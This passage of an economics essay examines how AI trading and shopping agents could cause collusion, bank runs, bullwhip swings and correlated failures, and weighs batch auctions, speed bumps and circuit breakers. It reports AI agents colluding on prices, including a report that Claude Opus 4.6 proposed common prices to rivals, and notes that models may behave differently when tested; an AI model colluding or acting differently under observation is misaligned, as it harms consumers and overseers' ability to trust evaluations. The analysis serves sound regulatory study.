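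The scheme worked when trend following was strong and when the arbitrageurs, who would normally sell an overpriced share, had limited capacity. With enough money to bet against the programs, they would have kept the price from reaching 118. Traders have profited from bubbles before. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held technology shares heavily during the boom and reduced many of these holdings before the shares fell. The new finding from the simulations is that programs can build the bubble together without anyone planning it.

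Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England described a similar danger before these results appeared. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) distinguishes traders who look for an asset's true value from those who predict other people's buying and selling. A trader of the second kind who expects more selling will sell an asset that is already cheap, which makes it cheaper. Reuters (2024) quoted Hall as saying that neural networks trading this way might learn "the value of actively amplifying an external shock". He stressed at the time that he was describing a possible future, not anything he saw in the market. He repeated the warning in November 2026.

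### How far the simulations carry over

The speculators in Dou and colleagues' experiments needed between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second of American trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years. No firm would pay to train its program for that long in a live market, so it would train it in a simulation first.

The programs in these studies learned against each other, while rival firms train theirs separately. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn matched pricing programs with partners they had not trained with, and collusion consistently broke down. It survived better when they restricted the strategies that the programs could learn. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, which they say helps collusion but is not essential.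 Firms that rent their software from one supplier would come closer to those conditions than firms that build their own.

Most of the experiments also have very few participants, all of them programs. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) analyses a market in which one seller abandons the collusive strategy for a simple rule that, over time, does at least as well as the best fixed price would have. That one seller is enough to lower the market price substantially, though not necessarily to the competitive level. The result is theoretical, and a real shopkeeper might instead copy the high price.

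Another objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection is reasonable for the noisy markets, where each program is only avoiding a trade that it has wrongly scored as bad, but weaker where programs punish each other for trading too much. In both cases, the price is equally inaccurate whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

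Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because programs do not detect that they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learner, though the simulated market may still differ from the real one. Language models may detect that they are being tested. Breeden noted in her June speech that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

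Language models do seem to need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other, and they reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes to the wording of the instructions made a large difference to how high the prices went. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, using a small open model and ten runs for each market size:

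| Sellers | Average rounds before lasting collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | None within 1,000 |

Completing 195 rounds would take about six months for a shop that reprices daily and about eight days for one that reprices hourly. More sellers made collusion harder, as the condition predicts, although a stronger model might achieve it with five sellers.

AI agents sometimes collude explicitly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that the model later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". This is much closer to ordinary price-fixing than tacit collusion is, and it requires messages between rivals, which can serve as evidence.

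These language-model experiments all involve sellers who see each other's prices. Traders in a share market see only one price, which random orders also move, so language models may not collude as readily there.

### Quiet markets and poor prices

If speculators do hold back, the market may look healthier than it is. When people value the asset at 100 but it is really worth 112, competing speculators move the price to 108, and it jumps by 4 when the news becomes public. Colluding speculators move it only to 106, so it then jumps by 6. A supervisor who watches volatility sees a calmer market until the announcement. But the share price is a less accurate guide for a company deciding whether to build a factory, and anyone who has borrowed to bet against the asset takes a larger loss all at once.

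Speculators that plan ahead produce the opposite pattern, in which the price overshoots the news and then falls back. The fall can trigger stop-loss orders and forced sales, as in the flash crashes, so a scheme that profits two programs can also cause losses for people who never traded against them.

Comparing prices before and after an announcement could in principle reveal both patterns, but other causes have the same effects on prices. Brian Weller found that share prices contain less of the coming earnings news when there is more algorithmic trading. Collusion would produce this result, but so would fast traders making research less profitable. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, and without such data it is very hard to tell the two explanations apart.

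## Does the comparison with finance hold?

Trading firms have wasted money on speed, withdrawn their offers for fear of better-informed rivals, and sold into the same falling market at the same moment. It doesn't follow that firms using AI to sell heaters or electricity will do likewise, because those outcomes depended on how financial markets work. The argument from finance relies on six premises about a market:

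1. The gain from knowing first is mostly a transfer from somebody else.
2. The rules reward whoever arrives first.
3. Offers stay open and bind whoever made them.
4. Firms react alike to the same signals.
5. Losses force firms to sell or buy more.
6. Nothing slows the reaction, such as stocks of goods, contracts, delays or a person who has to approve each step.

No bad outcome requires all six. A wasteful race requires only that the gain is mostly a transfer and that the rules reward arriving first. Withdrawal of offers requires offers that bind, since a seller who can check the news before confirming each sale has little to fear from leaving a price on display. Correlated failure requires similar reactions. A crash requires similar reactions, forced trades and nothing to slow them. (Tacit collusion depends on something else, a small number of sellers who can quickly see and match each other's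 prices.)

The three conditions for a crash work together. Suppose bad news pushes a price down by 1%, and firms that lose money as a result have to sell, which pushes it down by a further k%. Those sales cause losses that force more sales, so the total fall in per cent is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The price falls 2% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, it keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it. k is larger when more firms react alike and when each has to sell more. If losses force nobody to sell, k is close to zero. The formula leaves out time, so it doesn't show the effect of delays. If each round takes a month, people who think the price is too low have a month to buy before the next round, whereas the last drop in May 2010 took half a second.

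Financial markets don't always meet these conditions either. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in many countries' government bonds. Market participants told the Bank that some of these funds cut their positions in 2026 and helped push up French bond yields. But the effect on other countries' bonds was limited, and the gap between buying and selling prices for British government bonds stayed within its normal range.

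### Customers who all switch at once

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how AI agents could unsettle a market such as energy or insurance. In its scenario, a few companies sell nearly the same service, and many households leave the shopping to agents. When one company cuts its price slightly, a huge number of agents switch to it. It responds to the rush by raising its price, so they all move to the next-cheapest company, which raises its price in turn. The scenario is hypothetical, and the report offers no measurements.

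This could happen even if the agents ran on different models. If every agent looks for the cheapest tariff, they will all find the same one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that using a variety of models doesn't help when agents affect each other through a shared environment.

It is harder to tell whether the loop would amplify anything. Suppose three energy suppliers each have 100,000 customers who pay £100 a month, and each supplier has bought their energy in advance for £80 per customer. The wholesale cost has since risen to £110. One supplier cuts its price to £98, expecting a few thousand new customers, but all 200,000 of its rivals' customers switch to it. It loses £12 a month on each new customer, or £2.4 million, more than the £1.8 million it makes on its original customers.

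Its two rivals, however, now have energy they don't need and can sell it at £110, making £3 million each. Households use as much energy as before, so their switching has little effect on the wholesale price. Forced selling of shares is different because it lowers the price that determines everyone else's losses. The switching loop would move customers back and forth between suppliers and could bankrupt a careless one, but it would be unlikely to set off a runaway change in the wholesale price. The supplier could also have closed the tariff to newcomers after 10,000 sign-ups.

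The £98 tariff resembles a market maker's outdated quote. Outdated prices have already damaged Britain's energy market, without any involvement from AI. When wholesale gas prices soared in 2021, many suppliers were bound by fixed tariffs or the government's price cap and had not bought enough energy in advance. Nearly thirty of them failed within about a year. The survivors withdrew their cheap fixed deals, leaving households with almost nothing to switch to.

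The regulator moved the failed suppliers' customers to other companies, which had to buy energy for them at higher prices. That could have bankrupted more suppliers, but the regulator let the companies recover the cost through everyone's bills. The National Audit Office estimated this cost at about £94 per household.

Contracts would slow the loop as well. Switching energy supplier takes a British household up to five working days, and many fixed tariffs carry exit fees. Most home insurance policies last a year, so going through three insurers and back to the first would take about three years.

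In insurance, AI agents might benefit customers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) models the British home insurance market of 2013 to 2018, in which companies attracted customers with a low first-year price and then raised it at renewal. Customers who never switched paid more, while the others spent time each year negotiating or changing insurers. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. Agents that switched insurers for every customer would have had a similar effect.

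The risk is more worrying when households' agents trade electricity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which herding by trading agents in a smart grid makes prices volatile. Here the agents' trades do move the price, and a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. But nobody has tested this at scale, and grid operators can limit how much power flows, whatever the agents have agreed.

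### Bank deposits

Bank deposits fit the argument much better. A bank lets customers take out their money in full whenever they like, and it pays them in the order they ask. If too many ask, the bank has to sell loans or bonds quickly, often at a loss. The loss gives the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw their money too.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed this way in March 2023. Depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning. Most of the money was above the $250,000 per customer that the American government insures. Many depositors were start-up companies that knew the same investors and heard the same warnings. They used phones and online banking, without AI agents, so most of the delay in withdrawing money from large business accounts had already gone.

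Fintech Takes raises the possibility that many uninsured depositors will hand their accounts to agents with instructions to minimise the risk of loss. The agents might then all withdraw in response to the same news, each doing what its owner wanted.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested how language models behave as depositors in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. Fifteen copies of one model held money in a bank that would survive if they stayed. They could withdraw in each of twelve rounds, and saw the bank's overall position one round late. The researchers ran the game five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 77% of the 35 runs, and with four of the models it failed every time.

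Two comparisons in the study are relevant to the conditions for a crash. In a crowdfunding game, agents could pledge money to a project or wait, and anyone who had pledged got a refund if it never started. Waiting did no lasting damage, and only 23% of projects failed to launch. In another version of the bank game, depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving. The bank then failed in 26% of runs. Membership also gave depositors information about each other, so the notice period may not fully explain this result.

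The 77% is not an estimate for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it could plausibly survive or fail, and they had no human players for comparison. Each depositor also gave only a probability of withdrawing, and the program decided at random, using that probability, whether the depositor withdrew. A depositor who reports a 5% chance in each of twelve rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, so small probabilities could have caused withdrawals that a model would not have made if asked simply whether to withdraw.

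The language models in the simulated investment fund behaved more calmly and made different choices only in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others do. Fu and colleagues' bank was in that range, so the two results are compatible. Anand and colleagues suggest that their results extend to bank runs.

### Moving money for a better interest rate

Agents may also move deposits to earn more interest rather than out of fear. American savings accounts pay 0.38% on average while the best online accounts pay over 4%, according to the investor newsletter *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*. The difference on $10,000 is about $360 a year.

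American bank chiefs doubt that this will matter much. In CeFPro's *Bank executives push back against AI deposit flight fears*, the head of U.S. Bank calls the concerns overstated, and many banks believe their customers' balances are too small to be worth moving. That explains well why people don't switch now, since someone with $2,000 in savings won't spend an afternoon opening an account to earn an extra $72 a year. But switching becomes worthwhile if an agent can do it in a minute. JPMorgan is itself testing an AI tool that moves customers' cash.

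McKinsey's *The end of inertia* estimates that if 10% to 20% of European consumers let agents move their cash, banks' interest margins could shrink by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. McKinsey advises banks on such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound urgent.

A shrinking margin is a result of ordinary competition, and customers gain most of what the banks lose. It also harms banks more slowly than a run does. But an agent that a household allows to move its savings for better interest can also move them in a panic. Insured depositors have no good reason to run, but an agent with a badly worded instruction to avoid all risk might do so anyway.

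The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that posed a systemic risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). It still judges the use of agents in critical functions to be limited. In November the committee asked for safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give to agents.

Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The restrictions preserve some delay in moving money, although banks also have a commercial reason to make leaving difficult. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. The project should produce evidence about trading sooner than about deposits.

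### Orders that swing more than sales

In supply chains, orders often vary more than the sales they are meant to cover, and the swings grow from shop to wholesaler to factory. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this bullwhip effect in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997).

Suppose a shop sells about 100 units a week. Deliveries take two weeks, so it aims to have two weeks of expected sales in stock or on order, and it forecasts sales from the average of the last four weeks. One week it sells 120. The average rises by 5 and the stock target by 10, so the shop orders 130. Four weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and it orders 90. A single rise of 20 in demand made the wholesaler's orders rise by 30 and later fall to 10 below normal.

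If a delivery takes L weeks, the shop averages p weeks of sales, and sales in different weeks are unrelated, then

variance of orders / variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²

With L = 2 and p = 4 the ratio is 2.5. If the wholesaler and the factory forecast the same way from the orders they receive, the variance of the factory's own orders is about 24 times that of the shop's sales.

Delay causes these swings, because a longer wait for deliveries makes every firm's orders less stable. In a stock market, by contrast, a pause gives buyers time to return. Whether anything slows the reaction is therefore the wrong test for a supply chain. AI that shortened deliveries to one week would lower the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.6, but AI that reacted only to the latest week's sales would raise it to 13 if deliveries still took two weeks.

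People are bad at this task. In John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), teams ran a simulated beer supply chain in which customer demand rose once and then stayed constant. Their costs averaged ten times the benchmark.

Results for AI are mixed, and they come from simulations of short, simple supply chains. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Afshin Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a program to fill one of the four positions in the same game. The program came close to the best possible result when its partners ordered sensibly, and did much better than the standard ordering rule when they ordered as people do. But in *The Collaboration Paradox* (Soumyadeep Dhar, 2025), language-model agents designed to cooperate did worse than simple rules without AI, because they hoarded stock and left the rest of the chain short.

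Real supply chains have ways of smoothing orders. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt, 2007) found in American industry data that orders varied more than sales for most wholesalers, but not for most retailers or manufacturers. Many firms know that demand will rise before Christmas and spread their purchases over earlier months. That requires holding stock, so a firm that lets AI cut its stocks to the minimum gives up some of its ability to smooth orders.

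### When a shared supplier goes down

An outage at a shared supplier is the purest form of correlated failure, because firms fail together without making any decision. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, slightly more than the worldwide annual prize from latency arbitrage in shares.

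Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million. It kept cancelling flights for days after other US airlines had largely recovered, which suggests that a firm's preparations matter as well as its choice of supplier.

On 20 October 2025, a timing fault between automated programs at Amazon's cloud business made a database service unreachable and disrupted websites and apps for about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range that shows how uncertain these costs are. The next month, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare briefly cut off ChatGPT and many other sites.

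OpenAI had its own long outage in June 2025, after a routine update disconnected many of its servers. Comparable loss estimates for AI outages are hard to find. At the time, most firms used chatbots to assist staff, who could carry on without them. The loss would be larger for a firm whose agents answered its customers and placed its orders, particularly if it had dismissed the people who used to do that work.

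These outages cost firms sales, but none turned into a crash. A shop that loses a day's sales does not have to sell off its inventory, and the supplier's repair ended the problem for nearly everyone. The danger to the wider economy is greater if an outage stops payments or trading, and the Bank of England warns that shared dependencies can intensify a disruption. A shared model that gives wrong answers might also do more damage than one that stops working, because firms notice an outage at once.

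### Sticky prices and full warehouses

A sceptic can point out that most markets lack nearly all the conditions for a crash. Prices rarely move fast enough. In *Five Facts about Prices* (2008), Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that a typical American consumer price, ignoring temporary sales, lasts 8 to 11 months. American businesses hold enough stock to cover roughly six weeks of sales. Above all, few owners of ordinary goods have borrowed on terms that force them to sell when the price drops. If the market price of heaters falls by 5%, the owner of a warehouse full of them can wait rather than sell.

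The reply is that agents will remove some of these delays, as earlier software did. Alberto Cavallo's *More Amazon Effects* (2018) found that prices at large American retailers typically lasted 6.7 months in 2008–2010 but about 3.7 months in 2014–2017, as online competition grew. Customers also slow the market down, because most don't compare prices every week, but the Financial Conduct Authority's *Mills Review* (2026) predicts that consumers will soon have agents acting for them, and that the risks will shift from harm within single firms to harm to the whole system.

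Human approval may not last either. Sarah Breeden said in her June speech that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Where approval is still required, reviewers may at some point start to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

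The reply is right about decisions but leaves out deliveries and forced sales. An agent can reorder heaters in a second, but the lorry still takes two days. Agents that all look for the best price will make reactions more alike, but they won't force shopkeepers to sell, as borrowers sometimes must. This is the main reason to doubt that AI will cause flash crashes in ordinary retail markets. It is a weaker reason for firms such as banks and energy suppliers, whose commitments require them to buy or pay at short notice.

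The table applies the six premises to the markets discussed so far, assuming AI agents become common in each. E marks entries based on evidence from real markets or experiments, and R marks entries based on reasoning about how the market works. The evidence for shopping agents comes from simulations with older models. The first three premises concern offers and races, so they don't apply to outages.

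| Market | Gain is a transfer | First to arrive wins | Offers bind | Firms react alike | Losses force trades | Nothing slows the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Partly (E) |
| Concert tickets | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | No (R) | Partly (R) |
| Shopping by AI agents | Partly (R) | Yes (E) | Partly (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) | Partly (R) |
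| Home buying by software | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | Yes (E) | Partly (E) | Partly (R) | No (E) |
| Freelance hiring | Partly (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Energy supply | Partly (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | Partly (E) | No (E) |
| Home insurance | Partly (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (E) |
| Bank deposits | Yes (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Partly (E) |
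| Supply-chain orders | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | Partly (E) | No (R) | No (E) |
| Shared cloud and AI suppliers | – | – | – | Yes (E) | No (R) | Yes (E) |

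## Trading rules from finance and where they would work

A trading rule from finance helps another market only if it removes a cause of trouble there. For example, a short delay on incoming orders (a speed bump) protects a seller who must honor her posted price, but a shop that checks each order before confirming it doesn't need one. Batch auctions and speed bumps change what a firm gains by arriving first, while circuit breakers stop trading or limit prices.

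### How a batch auction ends a race

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price. *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) suggests an interval of 10 or 100 milliseconds. Traders can change or withdraw their orders until the interval ends, and nobody sees the others' new orders before then. Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction.

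The rule matters when news arrives, but usually it makes no difference. In most tenths of a second nobody trades a given share, and a lone investor who wants one buys it at the market maker's price, as she would today.

In the earlier sniping example, a market maker is offering a share at 100.10 when a public signal moves its value from 100 to 101, and eight other fast firms see the signal when she does. On a continuous exchange, she loses 0.90 eight times out of nine. If the exchange instead runs an auction every 100 milliseconds and the jump comes 40 milliseconds into the interval, she has 60 milliseconds to raise her price, hundreds of times longer than the fastest firms need.

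Even if her software fails and the old offer stays in place, she loses almost nothing. All eight rivals want a share worth 101, and because arriving early gives none of them priority, they outbid each other until bids reach about 101. The auction price is the one at which the number of shares wanted equals the number for sale, so she sells for about 101.

A head start is still profitable when news arrives so late in the interval that only one firm can react. If one firm buys a cable that puts it 3 milliseconds ahead of everyone else, it can snipe only when the jump falls in the last 3 of the 100 milliseconds, which is 3% of the time. With one jump of size 1 per unit of time, the cable earns at most 0.03, but speed in that example costs 0.1. The cable loses money at any interval longer than 30 milliseconds. If a second firm buys it too, the two bid against each other and earn even less.

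The protection depends on at least two firms having the same information before the interval ends. If only one fund's software has interpreted a company filing, nobody bids against the fund, and it buys at 100.10 as before. This limits what batch auctions can do about AI, because some programs take longer than others to process news. A small program that recognises a phrase in a headline can trade in the first auction after the news, while a large language model that needs half a second must wait until the fifth or sixth. An interval long enough for the slower models would have to last seconds.

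### Taiwan's five-second auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched buyers and sellers every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Budish and his colleagues recommend the opposite change, so their theory predicts that market makers should have started losing more to better-placed traders after the switch.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, tested the prediction on the 100 largest Taiwanese companies. Because the switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, they paired each company with a similar Korean one and compared November to January with May to July. They measured adverse selection as how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. Adverse selection rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points. After adjusting for the change in Korea and for changes in volume and volatility,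 they found a rise of 36%.

Investors' trading costs rose by only 5%, or about 0.01% of the value traded. The rest of what market makers charge fell by 11%, perhaps because they could resell a share at any moment instead of waiting for the next auction. In the least traded third of companies, the two changes cancelled out. Prices did not become clearly more accurate, since only one of four measures improved.

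Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the same switch had the opposite effects, with narrower spreads, steadier prices and more trading. The paper compares Taiwan with Hong Kong instead of Korea, and Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest market makers, profits from continuous trading. The disagreement may also come partly from measurement. An auction has no standing price that an investor can accept, so Indriawan and colleagues had to construct a spread from the orders left over after each auction. Their results held when they added the worst months of the pandemic back in, which makes them more credible, but one switch in one market can't settle the question.

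Five seconds between auctions was probably still too long. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, studied the years from 2010 to 2014, when Taiwan's exchange cut the interval in four steps from 25 seconds to 5. The market worked better after the cuts, and they expected further gains down to about 2 seconds. The objection that batch auctions make investors wait therefore has some force for intervals of several seconds, but almost none for a tenth of a second, which is shorter than a blink. Taiwan never tried intervals that short, however.

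### Short auctions in Europe

Cboe, an exchange company, launched what it calls periodic auctions in Europe in 2015, each lasting at most 100 milliseconds. They handled very little trading until 2018, when the European Union capped trading in dark pools, which are venues that hide orders until they trade. Some of that trading moved into the auctions, and regulators worried that traders were using them to get round the caps, according to *Cboe Europe Defends Periodic Auctions* (Basar, 2018).

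The auctions have kept growing since. In 2025 their turnover exceeded 10% of turnover in continuous public trading for the first time, according to *Periodic auctions*, an article by Bossard, an analyst at a data company. SMSG (2026), the stakeholder group that advises the EU's markets regulator, warned in July against crediting the caps too quickly and noted that speed brings less advantage in an auction. The same month OneChronos (2026), an American operator of auction-only markets, opened trading venues in Britain and the EU.

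Growth shows that investors like the auctions, but not that the auctions improve the market. *Frequent Batch Auctions Under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2020), a draft about British shares, found that the auctions improved liquidity. The published version, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2023), links them to worse liquidity and less accurate prices. Both versions found some reduction in adverse selection, though the draft found it only in the most liquid shares.

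The European auctions also run alongside continuous exchanges, where a market maker with an old price can still lose a race and firms still need fast equipment to compete. The European data therefore cannot show what would happen if every exchange in a market held auctions.

Thin batches are a more serious worry than delay. Besson, Falck and Morin (2026), in *Where to best source Passive Liquidity*, found that periodic auctions' share of trading fell from 19% to 13% when prices were trending, while the main exchanges' share rose from 44% to 51%. Traders seem to leave the auctions when prices are moving in one direction, which is also when a market most needs buyers. (The three researchers work for Euronext, which runs some of those main exchanges.)

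Exchanges have financial reasons to avoid batch auctions. Trading volume in Taiwan rose by about 6% relative to Korea after the switch from batch auctions to continuous trading, and exchanges charge by volume. Many also sell fast connections, which would be worth much less if speed no longer gave traders an advantage. Budish adds that regulators want strong proof before they require a new design, and nobody can supply that proof until an exchange has tried the design.

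### Drawing lots and auctioning tickets

In many countries, people book visa interviews and other public appointments online, for free and first come, first served. Scalpers use software to take the appointments as soon as they appear, then sell them. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (2021), Rustamdjan Hakimov, C.-Philipp Heller, Dorothea Kübler and Morimitsu Kurino proposed collecting applications over a period and then allocating the appointments by random draw.

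The proposal works because each appointment is booked under a name. Under first come, first served, a scalper books under invented names, finds a buyer, then cancels the booking and instantly rebooks it under the buyer's name, the step where speed matters most. Under the draw, a cancelled appointment goes into the next batch, where the scalper's customer has the same chance as everyone else, so the scalper has nothing to sell. In the four economists' laboratory experiment, scalpers made money under first come, first served when demand was high enough, and stayed out of the market under the draw.

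A draw ends the wasteful spending only if the seller can check identities. Suppose a concert hall drew lots for $80 tickets that would resell for $150, and let people enter as often as they liked. A broker with 1,000 accounts would have 1,000 times the chance of a fan with one. This is almost exactly Tullock's contest, with accounts in place of cables, and brokers would spend much of the $70 resale profit per ticket on entries.

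An auction removes the profit that buyers race for. Ticketmaster sold some concert seats by auction in the mid-2000s, and Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish compared the results with resale prices on eBay in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (2017). The auctions roughly doubled what performers earned from those seats and, on average, nearly eliminated the profit from reselling them, but they did not catch on. Performers who set low prices on purpose may not want to be seen charging what the richest fans will pay, and a lottery for tickets printed with the buyer's name suits them better.

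The longest-running example is the system that matches American medical students with hospitals. Hospitals raced to hire students ever earlier until the early 1950s, when both sides began to submit ranked lists to a central office that matched everyone at once. The system succeeded because nearly all of them took part. A hospital that could fill its places with good students before the match would have had little reason to wait for it.

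Setting prices simultaneously doesn't guarantee low prices, however. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to notify the government of the next day's price by the afternoon and keep it for 24 hours, so no station can react within the day. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that stations in Perth still learned to raise prices together, with BP leading. As in the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting isn't profitable when rivals can respond after only a day, and stations can see their rivals' exact prices on the government's website.

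An AI shopping agent can run an auction for its owner without a regulator, by waiting ten seconds and comparing all the offers it has received.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a small delay imposed on orders so that being slightly faster brings no advantage. Its effect depends on which orders it delays.

IEX, which became a full American stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. The delay is symmetric, applying to a market maker's cancellation as well as to a sniper's order, so by itself it does not change the race between them. If the cancellation enters the coil 5 microseconds after the order, it also comes out 5 microseconds after, and the sniper still wins.

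IEX also protects its customers by offering orders whose price follows the market automatically. Its own computer updates these orders without going through the coil. Suppose a share's price rises on other exchanges, a sniper's order reaches IEX 20 microseconds later, and IEX's computer needs 250 microseconds to notice the rise. The sniper's order leaves the coil 370 microseconds after the rise, when IEX has already updated the price.

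Edwin Hu, then an economist at America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) that markets worked somewhat better once IEX became a full exchange. But IEX handled only a few per cent of trading, and Hu's result combines the effect of a new exchange with the effect of its access delay.

An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade immediately, not cancellations. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one in 2015, with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. A market maker there no longer has to be the fastest if she can react within about a millisecond. In London, slower firms posted more than half of the offers that racing firms took, so a rule like this could help many of them.

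The cost falls on investors who see a price and cannot get it. Suppose a pension fund wants 1,000 shares and sends orders to several exchanges at once. The trades on the other exchanges finish first, and market makers on Alpha see them and withdraw their quotes before the fund's order emerges from the delay. Haoming Chen and colleagues concluded in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that Alpha's market makers gained from this while trading across the Canadian market became more expensive. Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) that costs across the market had changed. Neither study found that the delay made Canadian trading cheaper overall.

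American regulators have been wary of rules that favour some traders over others. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's plan to delay incoming trades by four milliseconds on one of its exchanges, because Cboe had not shown that the plan was fair to the traders it would slow down.

In his slides, Budish rejects some other ways of slowing traders. Requiring every offer to stand for a minimum time would make sniping worse, since the market maker could not withdraw an old price even if she noticed it in time. A tax on each trade would discourage sniping, but it would have to be large, and ordinary investors would end up paying it.

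### Bets placed during the match

Betting exchanges have used asymmetric delays for years. On Betfair, customers offer odds and other customers accept them, much as on a stock exchange. Once a match has started, the exchange holds each new bet for some seconds before accepting it, but customers can cancel existing offers immediately. The delay lasts seconds because spectators in the stadium see a goal seconds before people watching on a screen. Some gamblers travel to tennis tournaments just to send the score ahead of the broadcast.

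A speed bump has to be longer than the gap it is meant to cover. If a viewer sees the match seven seconds late and the exchange holds bets for five, a spectator at the match can still take the viewer's outdated odds for two seconds. For big football events such as goals and penalties, Betfair also suspends the market and cancels open offers. It can do this because its staff see the same events as the gamblers, but a stock exchange has no comparable way to see the news that moves a share.

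Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, had the same problem when they expanded into live sport. Kalshi, one of the two largest, began offering sports contracts in January 2025. The other, Polymarket, adopted a three-second delay on sports orders that would otherwise trade immediately.

In January 2026 Polymarket introduced something closer to a tax, a fee on traders who accept posted offers in its 15-minute markets on cryptocurrency prices. It pays the money to the traders who post the offers. Suppose a contract on offer at 50 cents becomes worth 52 because bitcoin has just jumped elsewhere. A one-cent fee halves the sniper's gain, and would remove it if the contract's value had risen by only one cent. Someone who only wants to bet on bitcoin pays the same fee, which is Budish's objection to taxes, but may get part of it back if the payments lead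 market makers to offer better prices.

Few other markets need this protection. Most online shops can cancel an order for a laptop mistakenly priced at $90, which already works as a delay. The closest match outside betting is probably a bank deposit, which customers can withdraw at any time at a fixed value. A notice period works like a speed bump for withdrawals, and in the experiment with AI depositors, far fewer banks failed in the version that included one.

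### Circuit breakers

A speed bump of a few milliseconds doesn't give people time to think. Circuit breakers are meant to provide that time by pausing a market or limiting its prices when prices move too far too fast. One paused trading in Chicago for five seconds in May 2010, and American regulators later extended the idea to individual shares.

Since 2013 each share has had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is usually 5% either way, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the best offers stay stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

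In the earlier example of the emptied order book, the band for a $40 share runs from $38 to $42. The investor selling 400 shares gets between $39 and $40 for the first 300, and the last 100 wait instead of selling for one cent each. The other investor's instruction to sell below $36 never takes effect. Accenture shares could not have traded at one cent under this rule.

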